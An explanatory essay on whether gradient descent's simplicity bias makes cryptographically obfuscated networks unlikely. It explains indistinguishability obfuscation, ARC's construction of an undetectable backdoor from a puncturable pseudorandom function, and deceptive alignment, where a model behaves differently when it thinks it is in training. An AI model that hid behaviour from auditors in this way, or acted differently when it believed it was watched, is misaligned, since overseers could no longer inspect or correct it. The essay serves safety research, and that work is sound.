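# Simplicity bias of gradient descent and whether ordinary training could produce cryptographically obfuscated networks

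## What the argument claims and the terms it needs

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks, at random initialization or after training, to compute functions of low complexity more often than expected by chance. Cryptographic obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but its code hides specified facts from every efficient algorithm, assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard. Both ideas bear on the AI safety question of whether an ordinary training run, with nobody trying to hide anything, could produce a network whose weights conceal its behavior as thoroughly as obfuscated code would. One argument is that this would happen rarely if ever, because training favors simple functions and obfuscated programs are not simple. The argument is plausible, but it shifts between claims about what a network computes and claims about how its weights are arranged,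 and either kind of claim can be true without the other.

### Networks and the functions they compute

A neural network takes a list of numbers as input and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sums. Training starts from random weights and uses gradient descent to reduce the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the wanted ones on the training examples. Each step calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w)$, where $w$ is the list of weights, $L$ the loss and $\eta$ a small step size. The essay *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* gives the example of a single block of weights measuring 4096 by 512 by 1024, about two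 billion numbers, which nobody can read in raw form.

A trained network's weights determine a function, a rule that assigns an output to every possible input. Different weights can determine the same function. For example, swapping two units in the same layer, together with their connections, changes the weights but leaves every output the same. Researchers call the many-to-one mapping from weights to functions the parameter-function map, and each setting of the weights is one implementation of its function.

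### Description length

The description length of an object, also known as its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it, with no limit on running time. It is very small for a string of a million zeros, and also for the first million binary digits of pi, although they look patternless. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly need a program of about a million bits, because there are so few short programs that fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. The description length of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes its output from its input. Time-bounded complexity adds the condition that the program must finish within a stated time.

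A short program may exist and still be very hard to find. For example, a pseudorandom generator stretches a secret 128-bit seed into a million bits that no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips. The description length of these bits is small, since the generator's code and the seed are enough to produce them, and their time-bounded complexity is also small because the generator runs fast. But someone who sees only the million bits can do little better than try the $2^{128}$ possible seeds.

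### What obfuscation promises

Jain, Lin and Sahai (2022), in *Indistinguishability obfuscation*, start with two programs that compute the same polynomial. One computes it as $(x+y)^{16} - (x-y)^{16}$. The other computes it multiplied out, as a sum of eight terms that begins $32x^{15}y + 1120x^{13}y^3$ and ends $32xy^{15}$. The two programs agree on every input (at $x = y = 1$ both return 65,536), but anyone who reads the code can tell which is which. Converting every program to a standard form, here the multiplied-out one, would hide the difference, but with many variables the standard form can be exponentially longer than the original, too long to write down.

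Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) is the feasible substitute. An iO obfuscator is an efficient randomized algorithm that takes in a circuit of logic gates and outputs another circuit computing the same function. It is secure if, for any two circuits $C_0$ and $C_1$ of the same size with $C_0(x) = C_1(x)$ on every input $x$, no efficient algorithm can tell $iO(C_0)$ from $iO(C_1)$ noticeably better than by guessing, even when given both original circuits.

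The guarantee of iO can protect secrets even though its definition does not mention them. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Achieve ‘Crown Jewel’ of Cryptography* (2020) illustrates this with a banking program that contains its owner's password. Suppose another program of the same size does the same job without exposing the password. If a reader could extract the password from the first program's obfuscated code, that reader could tell the two obfuscations apart, which the definition rules out. So iO hides whatever some equivalent program of that size would hide. It cannot hide facts that every implementation reveals, and it does not hide the function, since anyone who holds the program can run it. Black-box obfuscation is a stronger notion, under which the code reveals nothing beyond what running it reveals. Barak, Sahai and five other researchers proved in 2001 that such obfuscation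 is impossible for programs in general.

For years it was unclear whether iO was possible either. Cryptographers proposed candidates from 2013 on, and other cryptographers broke many of them. Then Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, built it from four assumptions about the hardness of long-studied problems, and they later needed only three. Nobody has proved any of these problems hard. A quantum computer would break one of the assumptions, and according to *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (2026) there is still no quantum-resistant version that rests on well-founded ones. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) point out in *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete* that the lattice-based candidates depend on newer assumptions, many of them already broken. Confidence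 in a hardness assumption rests on the failure of attacks so far. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses that had always been present in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

### The worst case: a backdoor that no efficient reader can find

The result that raises the worry about AI comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2025) study backdoors, which are hidden changes that make a model behave differently on inputs carrying a secret trigger. Their motive is an analogy with deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well when it sees signs that it is in training and badly when it doesn't. Such a system would resemble a model with a backdoor, except that nobody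 would have planted the backdoor.

The argument uses a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$. A trigger $x^*$ is then drawn at random from that distribution. Next, the attacker produces a backdoored function $f^*$ that disagrees with $f$ at the trigger but on at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall. The defender receives either $f$ with an ordinary random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must decide which it is after seeing the function's complete code. In an earlier test, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir hid a backdoor in a model's random features. The defender's task here is easier in one respect, because the defender also has the suspect input.

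A defender with unlimited computing time nearly always wins if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. The VC dimension measures how rich a class of functions is, and for neural networks it is similar to the number of weights. A defender limited to polynomial time can do no better than chance against polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks. The proof assumes that iO exists and that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

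The first ingredient is a puncturable pseudorandom function, which can be built from one-way functions. A pseudorandom function $C_K$ uses a secret key $K$ to turn each input into an output bit, and nobody without the key can efficiently tell the outputs from coin flips. The function is puncturable if the owner of $K$ can make a second, punctured key that works on every input except one chosen point. Someone who has only the punctured key still can't efficiently tell the output at that point from a coin flip.

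The attacker picks $K$ at random and publishes $f = iO(C_K)$. Once the attacker knows the trigger $x^*$, they write a new program. On $x^*$, the program returns a stored bit that is the opposite of $C_K(x^*)$. On any other input, it computes the answer with the punctured key. The obfuscated version of this program is $f^*$, which differs from $f$ on one of the $2^n$ possible $n$-bit inputs.

The proof that the defender cannot tell $f$ from $f^*$ uses a third program $\tilde f$, built exactly like $f^*$ but with the correct bit stored. It computes the same function as $f$, so iO makes the two indistinguishable (the smaller circuit needs some padding, since the definition covers only circuits of equal size). iO does not cover the step from $\tilde f$ to $f^*$, because they compute different functions. That step relies on the security of the puncturing. The two programs differ only in the stored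 bit, so anyone who could tell them apart could also tell the true value of $C_K(x^*)$ from a coin flip while holding only the punctured key, which the puncturing is designed to prevent. Together, the two steps make $f$ indistinguishable from $f^*$.

This is a worst-case theorem in a strong sense, because the attacker may choose the original function as well as the backdoor, and chooses a function that performs no useful task. A defender who knew $K$ could compute the correct bit and win, which is one reason ARC hopes a record of training might help against obfuscation in practice.

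### The argument from simplicity bias

That such circuits exist does not mean that gradient descent would ever land on one. The reply from simplicity bias tries to turn this gap into an argument, with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Gradient descent favors functions of low complexity.
2. Cryptographic obfuscation needs structure with a high description length.
3. Nothing in ordinary training pays for that structure.
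4. So it would rarely arise without a deliberate designer.

The numbered form of the argument is a reconstruction, and ARC does not argue from simplicity bias. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson imagines a developer who trains a model to shut down when given a code phrase and deliberately obfuscates this failsafe within the weights, so that the model could not find it by examining itself.

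Premise 1 answers a puzzle described in *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*. Large networks can approximate almost any function, including many that fit the training data and fail on everything else, yet training often selects one that generalizes. The forum post *Bias towards simple functions; application to alignment?* discusses the suggestion that networks favor solutions that are simple in the Kolmogorov sense. It is less clear whether gradient descent causes this preference. *Neural Redshift* (2024) attributes it to the architecture, finds it already in networks with random weights, and criticizes earlier work for confounding the effects of architecture and gradient descent. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias* (2025) alters the preference by changing the activation function, the fixed nonlinear step between layers. If the preference does come from the architecture, premise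 1 describes a tendency of current designs rather than a general property of learning.

A larger difficulty is that premise 1 is about functions, while obfuscation is a property of implementations. In ARC's proof, $f$ and the plain circuit $C_K$ compute the same function, so they score the same on every measure of the function's complexity, and a bias toward simple functions cannot favor one over the other. The argument therefore needs premise 3 to supply the further claim that training also prefers simple implementations, or at least that it cannot reach the obfuscated ones.

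The argument concerns only concealment, so even if sound, it would not show that trained models behave well. ARC worries that many forms of regularization, which push a model toward more "normal" functions, may favor deceptive alignment, because reasoning from goals to actions is a deep and general strategy.

### Cryptographic obfuscation and ordinary opacity

*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, ARC's 2024 post about the work, calls it "rather unlikely" that ordinary training would produce anything as precise as an obfuscated, punctured pseudorandom function. The post also calls it "much more plausible" that a trained network could be punctured and obfuscated in an informal sense, and notes that most trained networks remain largely obfuscated to the people who study them. Neither of these likelihood judgments is based on a calculation.

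The evidence for the more worrying judgment is that human readers have mostly failed so far. This is ordinary opacity, which means that people cannot yet read a network, but there is no proof or assumption that reading it is computationally hard. A person can have every weight and operation of an image classifier written out and still be unable to say how it recognizes a cat. A better method might change that next year. With iO, by contrast, an efficient method for telling apart the obfuscations of two equivalent programs would refute an assumption that cryptographers have spent decades attacking.

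ARC's *Competing with sampling* aims for full, algorithmic understanding, in which an algorithm takes an explanation of a network as input and uses it to estimate the network's average behavior. A mechanistic explanation in this sense is an account of behavior deduced from the weights, and it could support such estimates even if it were far too long for any person to follow. So a suitable program might understand a network that no person could. Cryptographic obfuscation would defeat the program too, at least for the facts that the obfuscation hides.

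Code can also look impenetrable without being secure. Jain and colleagues report that a 2021 contest for heuristic obfuscation methods drew 97 submissions, and that attackers broke every one before the contest ended. These programs failed even though people had designed them to hide something, which gives some support to ARC's doubt that training would produce secure obfuscation by accident. But this does little to help an auditor who has a month to check a model and no method that works on it.

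Three claims need separate treatment: that trained networks compute simple functions, that their weights are readable, and that their weights are not cryptographically hidden. If weights are readable, they are not cryptographically hidden, but weights without cryptographic hiding can still be impossible for anyone to understand. Showing that a network computes a simple function does not establish that its weights are readable or that they are free of cryptographic hiding.

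Experiments on networks with random weights, and on networks during training, bear on premise 1. Premise 2 is a question for description-length theory. The useful evidence on premise 3 comes from taking trained networks apart and measuring what their weights contain, including leftover randomness and memorized facts. Evolved designs test the conclusion, because evolution also produces working systems without a designer. The conjecture that the history of training always yields an explanation of the finished network also tests the conclusion.

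## How many bits an obfuscated program costs

Premise 2, that cryptographic obfuscation needs structure with a high description length, is false as stated. An obfuscated program may fill gigabytes and look like noise, but it can be described briefly by giving the original program, the obfuscator, and the seed for the obfuscator's random numbers. A weaker version still holds, in which obfuscation adds some bits to the description and nothing in training rewards them.

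### The upper bound

Let $P$ be a program of $k$ bits and $O$ an obfuscator whose code takes $c$ bits. The obfuscator is randomized, so besides $P$ it takes in a string of coin flips $r$, and its output is $O(P; r)$. It may need billions of coin flips, and these are the only ingredient that could make the output's description long. But a computer can get them from a pseudorandom generator $G$ that stretches a 256-bit seed $s$. If $c$ includes the generator's code, anyone can reproduce the output from the code, $P$, $s$ and an instruction to run the obfuscator on $P$ with the coins $G(s)$. So

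$$K\big(O(P; G(s))\big) \le k + c + 256 + \text{a few dozen bits},$$

where $K$ is description length and the last term covers the instruction and the marks that separate the parts. The size of the output does not appear in the bound. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the general rule, $K(f(x)) \le K(x) + K(f) + \text{constant}$. Applying a fixed procedure to an object adds at most the procedure's own description length.

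Using so short a seed doesn't weaken the obfuscation. If an efficient reader could tell $O(P; G(s))$ from an obfuscation of $P$ made with real coin flips, it could also tell the generator's output from random strings by using each string as the obfuscator's coins and examining the result. That would break the generator. Now take two equivalent programs $P_0$ and $P_1$ of equal size. An efficient reader can't detect a switch from seeded to real coins for $P_0$, then a switch from $P_0$ to $P_1$ (by the definition of iO), then a switch back to seeded coins for $P_1$. It therefore can't tell the seeded obfuscations of the two programs apart.

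According to Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, the Ethereum Foundation's Machina iO team found that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. If the obfuscator and all its libraries came to 10 megabytes (an assumed figure) and it generated its random bits from a seed, the file's description length would be at most about one five-thousandth of its size.

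If $R$ random bits come from real coin flips instead, and all of them leave a trace in the output, a typical output takes about $R$ more bits to describe, because coin flips can't be compressed. Premise 2 is true of such programs, but only because they contain a lot of noise.

### Short programs that are hard to see through

The basic ingredients of cryptography are small, which matters because the bound would be of little use if $k$ and $c$ had to be enormous. One is the block cipher, which scrambles a fixed-size block of bits under a secret key. Finzi and colleagues point out that JAX, a machine learning library, makes its random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on with a block cipher, using the seed as the key. Hash functions, which condense a file of any length into a short fingerprint, are also compact. SHA-256, a standard one, takes roughly a hundred lines of code.

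The puncturable pseudorandom function in ARC's backdoor proof needs little more than such a generator. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) describes the classic construction, a binary tree of keys. The secret key is at the root. A generator expands it into two keys, left and right, and expands each of these in turn. The function's output on the input 011 is the key reached from the root by going left, right, right. Puncturing the function at 011 means handing over the keys that branch off this path, which are at 1, 00 and 010. These keys are enough to compute the other seven outputs, and none of them leads to 011.

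Describing the innocent function $f = iO(C_K)$ takes the code for the tree, the key $K$, the obfuscator and its seed. Describing the backdoored $f^*$ takes all of that plus the trigger and the instructions for puncturing, since $K$ and the trigger together determine the punctured key and the flipped bit. With 128-bit inputs, the trigger adds 128 bits and the instructions add a little more. Under ARC's assumptions, no efficient algorithm can tell the two programs apart by reading their code.

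Hard functions are also small when measured in logic gates. *The Exact Complexity of Pseudorandom Functions and Tight Barriers* (Fan, Li and Yang, 2021) proves that if pseudorandom functions exist, some of them on $n$-bit inputs need only $2n + o(n)$ two-input gates, where $o(n)$ is a term that becomes negligible relative to $n$ as $n$ grows. It also proves, without any assumption, that about $2n$ gates is the minimum. For $n = 1{,}000$ the main term is 2,000 gates. Each gate takes about 28 bits to write down (4 for the operation and 12 for each of the two inputs), for a total of 7 kilobytes. This total leaves out the $o(n)$ term, which may well be larger than the main term at practical sizes, so it indicates how the size grows with $n$ and shouldn't be taken as the size of a usable design.

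Rule 30, a cellular automaton, is simpler still. It updates each cell in a row of 0s and 1s based on that cell and its two neighbors. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, so eight bits specify the whole rule. Researchers believe that running it backward is hard, although cryptographers don't rely on it. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on eight steps of rule 30. The networks reached the theoretical limit when predicting the later row from the earlier one, but fell short of it in the reverse direction.

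### Prior odds

A defender of premise 2 can still argue that a learner that favors short descriptions should prefer the plain program, because the obfuscated one takes more bits to describe. To measure this preference, suppose the learner picks each program with probability proportional to $2^{-\text{length}}$.

The plain program $P$ then has weight $2^{-k}$. An obfuscated version made with $R$ real coin flips has a description of $k + c + R$ bits, so its weight is $2^{-(k+c+R)}$. If $R$ is a billion, any particular obfuscated version is hopelessly improbable. But there are $2^R$ of them, and together they weigh

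$$2^R \times 2^{-(k+c+R)} = 2^{-(k+c)}.$$

Dividing by the weight of $P$ gives odds of $2^{-c}$ for some obfuscated version of $P$ against $P$ itself. The coin flips cancel out, so these odds depend only on the length of the obfuscator. Generating the coin flips from a 256-bit seed gives the same odds, because the seed lowers the weight of each obfuscated version by a factor of $2^{256}$, but there are $2^{256}$ possible seeds.

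Even an impossibly compact obfuscator of 100 bits would give the obfuscated program odds of about $10^{-30}$ relative to the plain one, and a one-kilobyte obfuscator would give about $10^{-2408}$. Training data cannot improve these odds, because the two programs give the same output on every input and so fit any dataset equally well. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds.

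The extra bits needed for obfuscation can easily be outweighed if anything in training rewards them. Suppose a variant with obfuscated parts fitted the data better by a thousandth of a bit per training example. Over a billion examples, that adds up to a million bits, far more than the 8,000 bits needed for a one-kilobyte obfuscator. Large networks use far more than 8,000 bits on things that help them predict. The argument from simplicity bias therefore depends on premise 3, that nothing in ordinary training rewards obfuscation, and hardly at all on the size of an obfuscated program. Changing only the implementation cannot improve the fit, so obfuscation would be rewarded only if it came with a useful change in the function, or if training responded to the weights in some other way.

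The same reasoning applies to tangled code that nobody designed to be secure. Suppose a procedure of $t$ bits turns tidy programs into tangled ones. The tangled versions together then have about $2^{-t}$ times the prior weight of the tidy original. If $t$ is 500 and $c$ is 8,000, tangled programs outweigh cryptographically obfuscated ones by a factor of $2^{7500}$. If a learner with this prior didn't find the tidy program, it would almost certainly find a tangled one rather than a cryptographically obfuscated one. This fits ARC's guess that informal obfuscation is much more plausible than the cryptographic kind.

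The exact exponents are unreliable for two reasons. First, description length depends on the programming language. Finzi and colleagues note that changing the language shifts all description lengths by at most a constant, but that constant matters here, because $c$ would be only a few bits in a language with a built-in "obfuscate" command. Which language corresponds to neural networks, and whether real networks follow a prior of this form at all, are partly empirical questions. Second, a learner with this prior can write down a short recipe and run it, whereas gradient descent has no step in which it runs an obfuscator. It would have to reach the large obfuscated program directly, through small changes to the weights that each tend to lower the loss. This probably makes obfuscation rarer than $2^{-c}$, but the prior-odds calculation does not establish that.

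### Describing trained weights by their training run

A trained network also has a recipe. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC treats training as an algorithm $T$ that turns a random seed $s$ into weights $\theta$, where the seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples. Given the dataset $D$, anyone can rerun the training, so

$$K(\theta \mid D) \le |T| + |s| + \text{constant},$$

provided that the hardware does its arithmetic in a reproducible way. The block of about two billion weights in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* takes up some 34 billion bits at 16 bits per weight. If the training code is 100 kilobytes long, the whole network that contains this block has a description of under a million bits, once the data are given.

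The bound on description length holds for every network that the training code can produce, so it would also hold for a cryptographically obfuscated network if some seed led to one. A low description length therefore can't show that a network's weights are readable or that they hide nothing.

AlphaZero, which learned board games such as chess by playing against itself, can be described without even a dataset. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal overview by one of its researchers, uses it as an example of a powerful network with no training set. In principle, a short program containing the rules of the games and the learning algorithm, plus a random seed, determines everything about the finished network. Finzi and colleagues use the same example to show a limitation of description length. The weights occupy megabytes and encode openings, tactics and the relative values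 of pieces, yet by this measure the network has learned almost nothing beyond the rules and the algorithm. The short program is also little help in predicting what the network will do in a given position, because running it takes thousands of hours on specialized chips and produces the same uninterpreted weights.

ARC's overview suggests supplementing the shortest program with a longer one that produces the network in less time, then a still longer and faster one, and so on. Together, these programs would show the network's structure. The idea's proposer calls this part of the agenda half-baked and says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type.

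Finzi and colleagues describe a way to estimate how many bits it takes to specify a trained network to a receiver who doesn't have the training data. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender transmits the first training example, compressed using the network's current predictions, and both train on it. They repeat this until the receiver has all the data and an exact copy of the trained network. Subtracting the bits needed to encode the data with the final network from the total sent gives an estimate of the information in the weights. This equals the area under the loss curve above the final loss. If the loss falls steadily from 8 bits per example to 2 over a million examples and then stays flat, the estimate is 3 million bits, whether the network has ten million weights or ten billion. The estimate is not a strict bound, and a more rigorous variant usually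 gives a result several times smaller. Both variants estimate how much information the network absorbed, but neither measures how legibly the weights store it.

### Circuit size

If description length can't rule out obfuscation, perhaps the size of the obfuscated program itself can, because it has to fit within a network's fixed number of weights and layers.

A preference for small circuits does not by itself rule out obfuscation. *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) recalls a procedure from the paper that first defined iO. The procedure takes a circuit, lists all circuits up to its size that compute the same function, and outputs the smallest, breaking ties alphabetically. Any two equivalent circuits of equal size lead to the same output, so nobody can tell which of them it came from. This satisfies iO's security condition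 perfectly and fails only on efficiency, because the search takes exponential time. A learner that always found the smallest implementation would therefore be a kind of obfuscator. It would not reproduce ARC's backdoor proof, because the step from the correct stored bit to the flipped one works only if an attacker on the puncturing could run the obfuscator quickly.

*Lower Bounds on the Overhead of Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (Lu, Mazor and colleagues, 2026) proves that an efficient iO scheme must add on the order of $s/\log s$ gates to a circuit of $s$ gates. For a circuit of a million gates, that is roughly 50,000 more, up to a constant factor. The proof assumes that no fast randomized algorithm solves every problem whose solutions are quick to check. If such an algorithm existed, iO with no overhead would be possible.

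In theory, the best constructions are not far above this. *On Succinct Obfuscation via Propositional Proofs* (Jain, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that general methods produce a program about twice as long as the original, plus a term that depends on the security level, and that doing better for all programs is an open problem. The factor of two arises because moving from one program to an equivalent one in small, undetectable steps requires room to write the second next to the first before switching over. Pairs of programs that are already close to each other need less room, and the paper's constructions get below twice the size for a large class of useful programs. These results concern the length of the program text, which can stay short while the running time grows. A network needs room for the unrolled computation, so the circuit results are the closer comparison.

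In practice the overhead is enormous. The 50-gigabyte file for a 4-bit circuit is more than eleven times the size of the two-billion-weight block above. Suegami (2025), in *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, listed among the software's limits that it encrypted a built-in key rather than the entire circuit and that its security settings might be too optimistic. Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025), in *Diamond iO*, estimate that their design speeds up one stage of the process by a factor of at least $2^{118}$. That stage now accounts for less than $10^{-31}$ percent of the estimated time to run an obfuscated program, but iO "remains far from practical". The team's 2026 roadmap, PSE's *Machina iO*, lists obfuscation at 64 bits or more as a goal.

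So a present-day network is too small to hold a sizable program obfuscated by these methods. This limit applies to current constructions. The theoretical overhead of a factor of two would fit easily into networks that are much larger than their tasks require. The lower bound doesn't help an auditor either, because it applies to algorithms that can obfuscate any circuit and doesn't imply that a single unreadable circuit must be large.

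### Measures with a limit on time or a place for noise

Time-bounded complexity, $K^t(x)$, is the length of the shortest recipe that produces $x$ within $t$ steps. It excludes recipes that would take longer than the age of the universe, but obfuscators are efficient by definition. If $t$ is long enough for the obfuscator to run, the bound of $k + c + 256$ bits still holds. A stricter limit, such as one hour for a file that takes six hours to make, would exclude the recipe and might raise the value toward the full 50 gigabytes. But it would also exclude the training runs that produce ordinary large networks, so those networks would look just as complex.

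We also can't measure $K^t$ efficiently without breaking pseudorandom generators. It is computable in principle by trying every short program for $t$ steps, but a fast method would distinguish a generator's output from coin flips by assigning low values to the output and high values to the flips.

Sophistication is meant to measure the structure in a string separately from its noise. The sophistication of $x$ is the description length of the simplest set $S$ that has $x$ as a typical member, meaning that picking $x$ out of $S$ takes nearly $\log_2 |S|$ bits. For a string of coin flips, $S$ can be the set of all strings of that length, so the sophistication is close to zero although the description length is as high as possible. For an obfuscated program, $S$ can be the set of all obfuscations of $P$. Specifying this set takes about $k + c$ bits, at most enough to describe the original program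 and the obfuscator, and leaves out the obfuscator's coin flips. In principle, sophistication could therefore count the obfuscator as additional structure, whereas the coin flips would obscure its contribution to description length.

Sophistication has no practical use as a test, however, because it is uncomputable. Finzi and colleagues use a theorem of Gregory Chaitin to show that, in any given formal system, nobody can prove that a particular string's sophistication exceeds a fixed limit, which is often no more than a few thousand bits. Sophistication also does not limit running time, so AlphaZero's weights score no higher than the short program that generates them.

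Epiplexity, which Finzi and colleagues introduce, combines the split between structure and noise with a time limit. Let $X$ be a random object, such as a dataset, and let $Q$ range over programs that can both sample objects and compute their probabilities within a time limit $T$. Choose the program $Q^*$ that minimizes

$$|Q| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 1/Q(X)\big],$$

the length of the model plus the expected length of the data when compressed with it. The epiplexity $S_T(X)$ is the first term for this best program, and the time-bounded entropy $H_T(X)$ is the second. They stand for the structure and the noise that an observer with limited computing time finds in $X$.

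Pseudorandom data illustrate how this differs from the older measures. The million bits that a generator makes from a 128-bit seed have small time-bounded complexity. Finzi and colleagues prove that for observers limited to polynomial time, such output has nearly maximal entropy, here about a million bits, and epiplexity close to a constant, which means it looks like noise to them.

The epiplexity of finished weights therefore can't reveal what obfuscation hides. Let $X_0$ and $X_1$ be obfuscations, made with fresh randomness, of two equivalent programs of equal size. If an efficient model compressed $X_0$ noticeably better than $X_1$, it could be used to tell the two apart, which iO rules out. The total $S_T + H_T$ must therefore be nearly the same for both, whatever secrets were visible in the original programs. High entropy in a network's weights isn't a sign of obfuscation either, because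 harmless leftover noise would also produce it.

Epiplexity is more informative about training data. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell automaton after 48 steps, using 100 million tokens for each of three rules. With rule 15, which is periodic, the loss fell quickly and then levelled off. With rule 54, which mixes order and disorder, it kept falling slowly as the models picked up more structure. With rule 30, the models made no progress. Training would also fail on a pseudorandom function, because a learner that predicted its outputs on new inputs better than chance would distinguish it from a random function, which it is designed to prevent. Training on input-output examples of $C_K$, the function in ARC's proof, would thus fail to produce a network that computes it, obfuscated or otherwise. The remaining case is networks that learn something useful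 from their data. Their functions are therefore not pseudorandom, but their weights could still be hard to read.

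## Simplicity bias in networks with random weights

The prior-odds calculation assumed a learner that halves a program's probability for every extra bit of length. Researchers can check whether untrained neural networks have any such preference by choosing the weights at random, recording which function the network computes, and repeating this millions of times.

For a given architecture, let $P(f)$ be the probability that random weights compute the function $f$. This is the share of weight space that the parameter-function map sends to $f$, so it counts every implementation of $f$, however convoluted. It describes only the starting point of training. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, found that how closely gradient descent follows these probabilities depends on the amount of training data.

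### The bound from algorithmic information theory

The theoretical reason to expect a bias comes from Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*. Their argument covers any computable map from a finite set of inputs to outputs, such as the map from weights to functions. Anyone who has the map's code can run it on every possible input and list all the outputs with their probabilities. A standard coding method then gives each output $x$ a code word of about $\log_2 (1/P(x))$ bits, with short words for common outputs. The code word and a fixed set of instructions together form a program that produces $x$. The description length of $x$ therefore can't exceed $\log_2(1/P(x))$ plus a constant, which rearranges to

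$$P(x) \le 2^{-K(x) + \text{constant}}.$$

An output that turns up once in a thousand samples, for instance, needs only about 10 bits beyond the fixed instructions.

Nobody can compute $K$, so the version that researchers use replaces it with an estimate $\tilde K$, usually based on a compression algorithm:

$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde K(f) + b}.$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the map but not on the function. Dingle and colleagues set $a$ to $\log_2 N$ divided by the highest value of $\tilde K$, where $N$ is the number of possible outputs, so that the bound falls to $1/N$ for the most complex output. The resulting $a$ is usually within a factor of ten of 1, and $b$ is 0 by default. Replacing $K$ with $\tilde K$ is a working assumption, which they support with tests on RNA folding, a model of the body clock and other systems.

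The bound has five conditions. The map must be nonlinear, have a short description compared with its outputs, have many more inputs than outputs, and have a large number of outputs. Neural networks easily satisfy these four. Their map has a short description because a short program can read a list of weights, place them in the architecture and evaluate the network on every input. This requirement matters in practice. When Dingle and colleagues used a 32-by-32 matrix of random entries as the core of a map, over half of the inputs produced fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, but these common outputs were not especially simple. The last condition is awkward to assume when studying obfuscation, because it requires that the map not produce a large fraction of pseudorandom outputs, whose complexity a compression algorithm would overestimate.

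Even where the conditions hold, the bound is only an upper limit on an output's probability. A map that produced all its outputs equally often would satisfy it, so the bound can't establish that a bias exists. It also doesn't imply that every simple function is likely. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* describes many simple outputs with probabilities far below the bound. According to *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, such outputs come from unusually simple inputs, and because few inputs are simple, these outputs have little total probability.

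### Counting functions in a small network

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) looks for the bias in a network small enough to count its functions. The network has seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each, and one binary output. The hidden units use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. There are $2^7 = 128$ possible input combinations, so a truth table listing the output for each one completely specifies the function. There are $2^{128}$ possible truth tables, about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, and the network can express almost all of them.

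In samples of up to ten billion random networks, some functions came up many times. If all $2^{128}$ of these functions were equally likely, a sample of that size would almost certainly contain no repeats. The $r$-th most common function had a probability close to $1/(88.7\,r)$, where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of $2^{128}$. By this formula, the most common function has a probability of about 1.1%, and the thousandth about one in 89,000. Extended to all $2^{128}$ functions, the formula implies probabilities that span about 39 orders of magnitude. Most of this range is extrapolation, because ten billion samples are too few to measure a probability much below $10^{-10}$.

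All the common functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, a measure based on how well a compression algorithm shortens the truth table. They also tended to have short Boolean formulas. Changing the distribution of the random weights made very little difference. The group found a similar pattern in a four-layer network that labeled 1,000 photographs. For that network, it had to estimate the probabilities indirectly and used a different measure of complexity.

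### Two theorems about random networks

Sampling shows that small networks have a bias but doesn't explain it. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, proved that the perceptron, the simplest network, has one. A perceptron multiplies each of $n$ input bits by a weight and outputs 1 if the sum is above zero. Let $t$ be the number of the $2^n$ possible inputs for which it outputs 1. If the random weights are as likely to be negative as positive, every value of $t$ from 0 to $2^n - 1$ has the same probability, $2^{-n}$.

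The case of two inputs shows why. Suppose the first weight is larger in absolute value than the second. If both weights are positive, the perceptron outputs 1 for the inputs 10, 01 and 11, so $t = 3$. If only the first is positive, it outputs 1 for 10 and 11, so $t = 2$. If only the second is positive, it outputs 1 only for 01, so $t = 1$. If both are negative, it never outputs 1, so $t = 0$. These four combinations of signs are equally likely, so the four values of $t$ are too.

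For seven inputs, this gives the function that always answers 0 a probability of 1 in 128, whereas a truth table filled by coin flips would be all zeros with probability $2^{-128}$. The theorem establishes a bias toward low entropy, which here means a lopsided ratio of 0s to 1s. Lopsided functions have short Boolean formulas, so this is also a bias toward simplicity, but a crude one, because the alternating table 0101... is very simple and has maximum entropy. The paper also proves that in very wide networks, the bias toward lopsided functions grows with each added ReLU layer.

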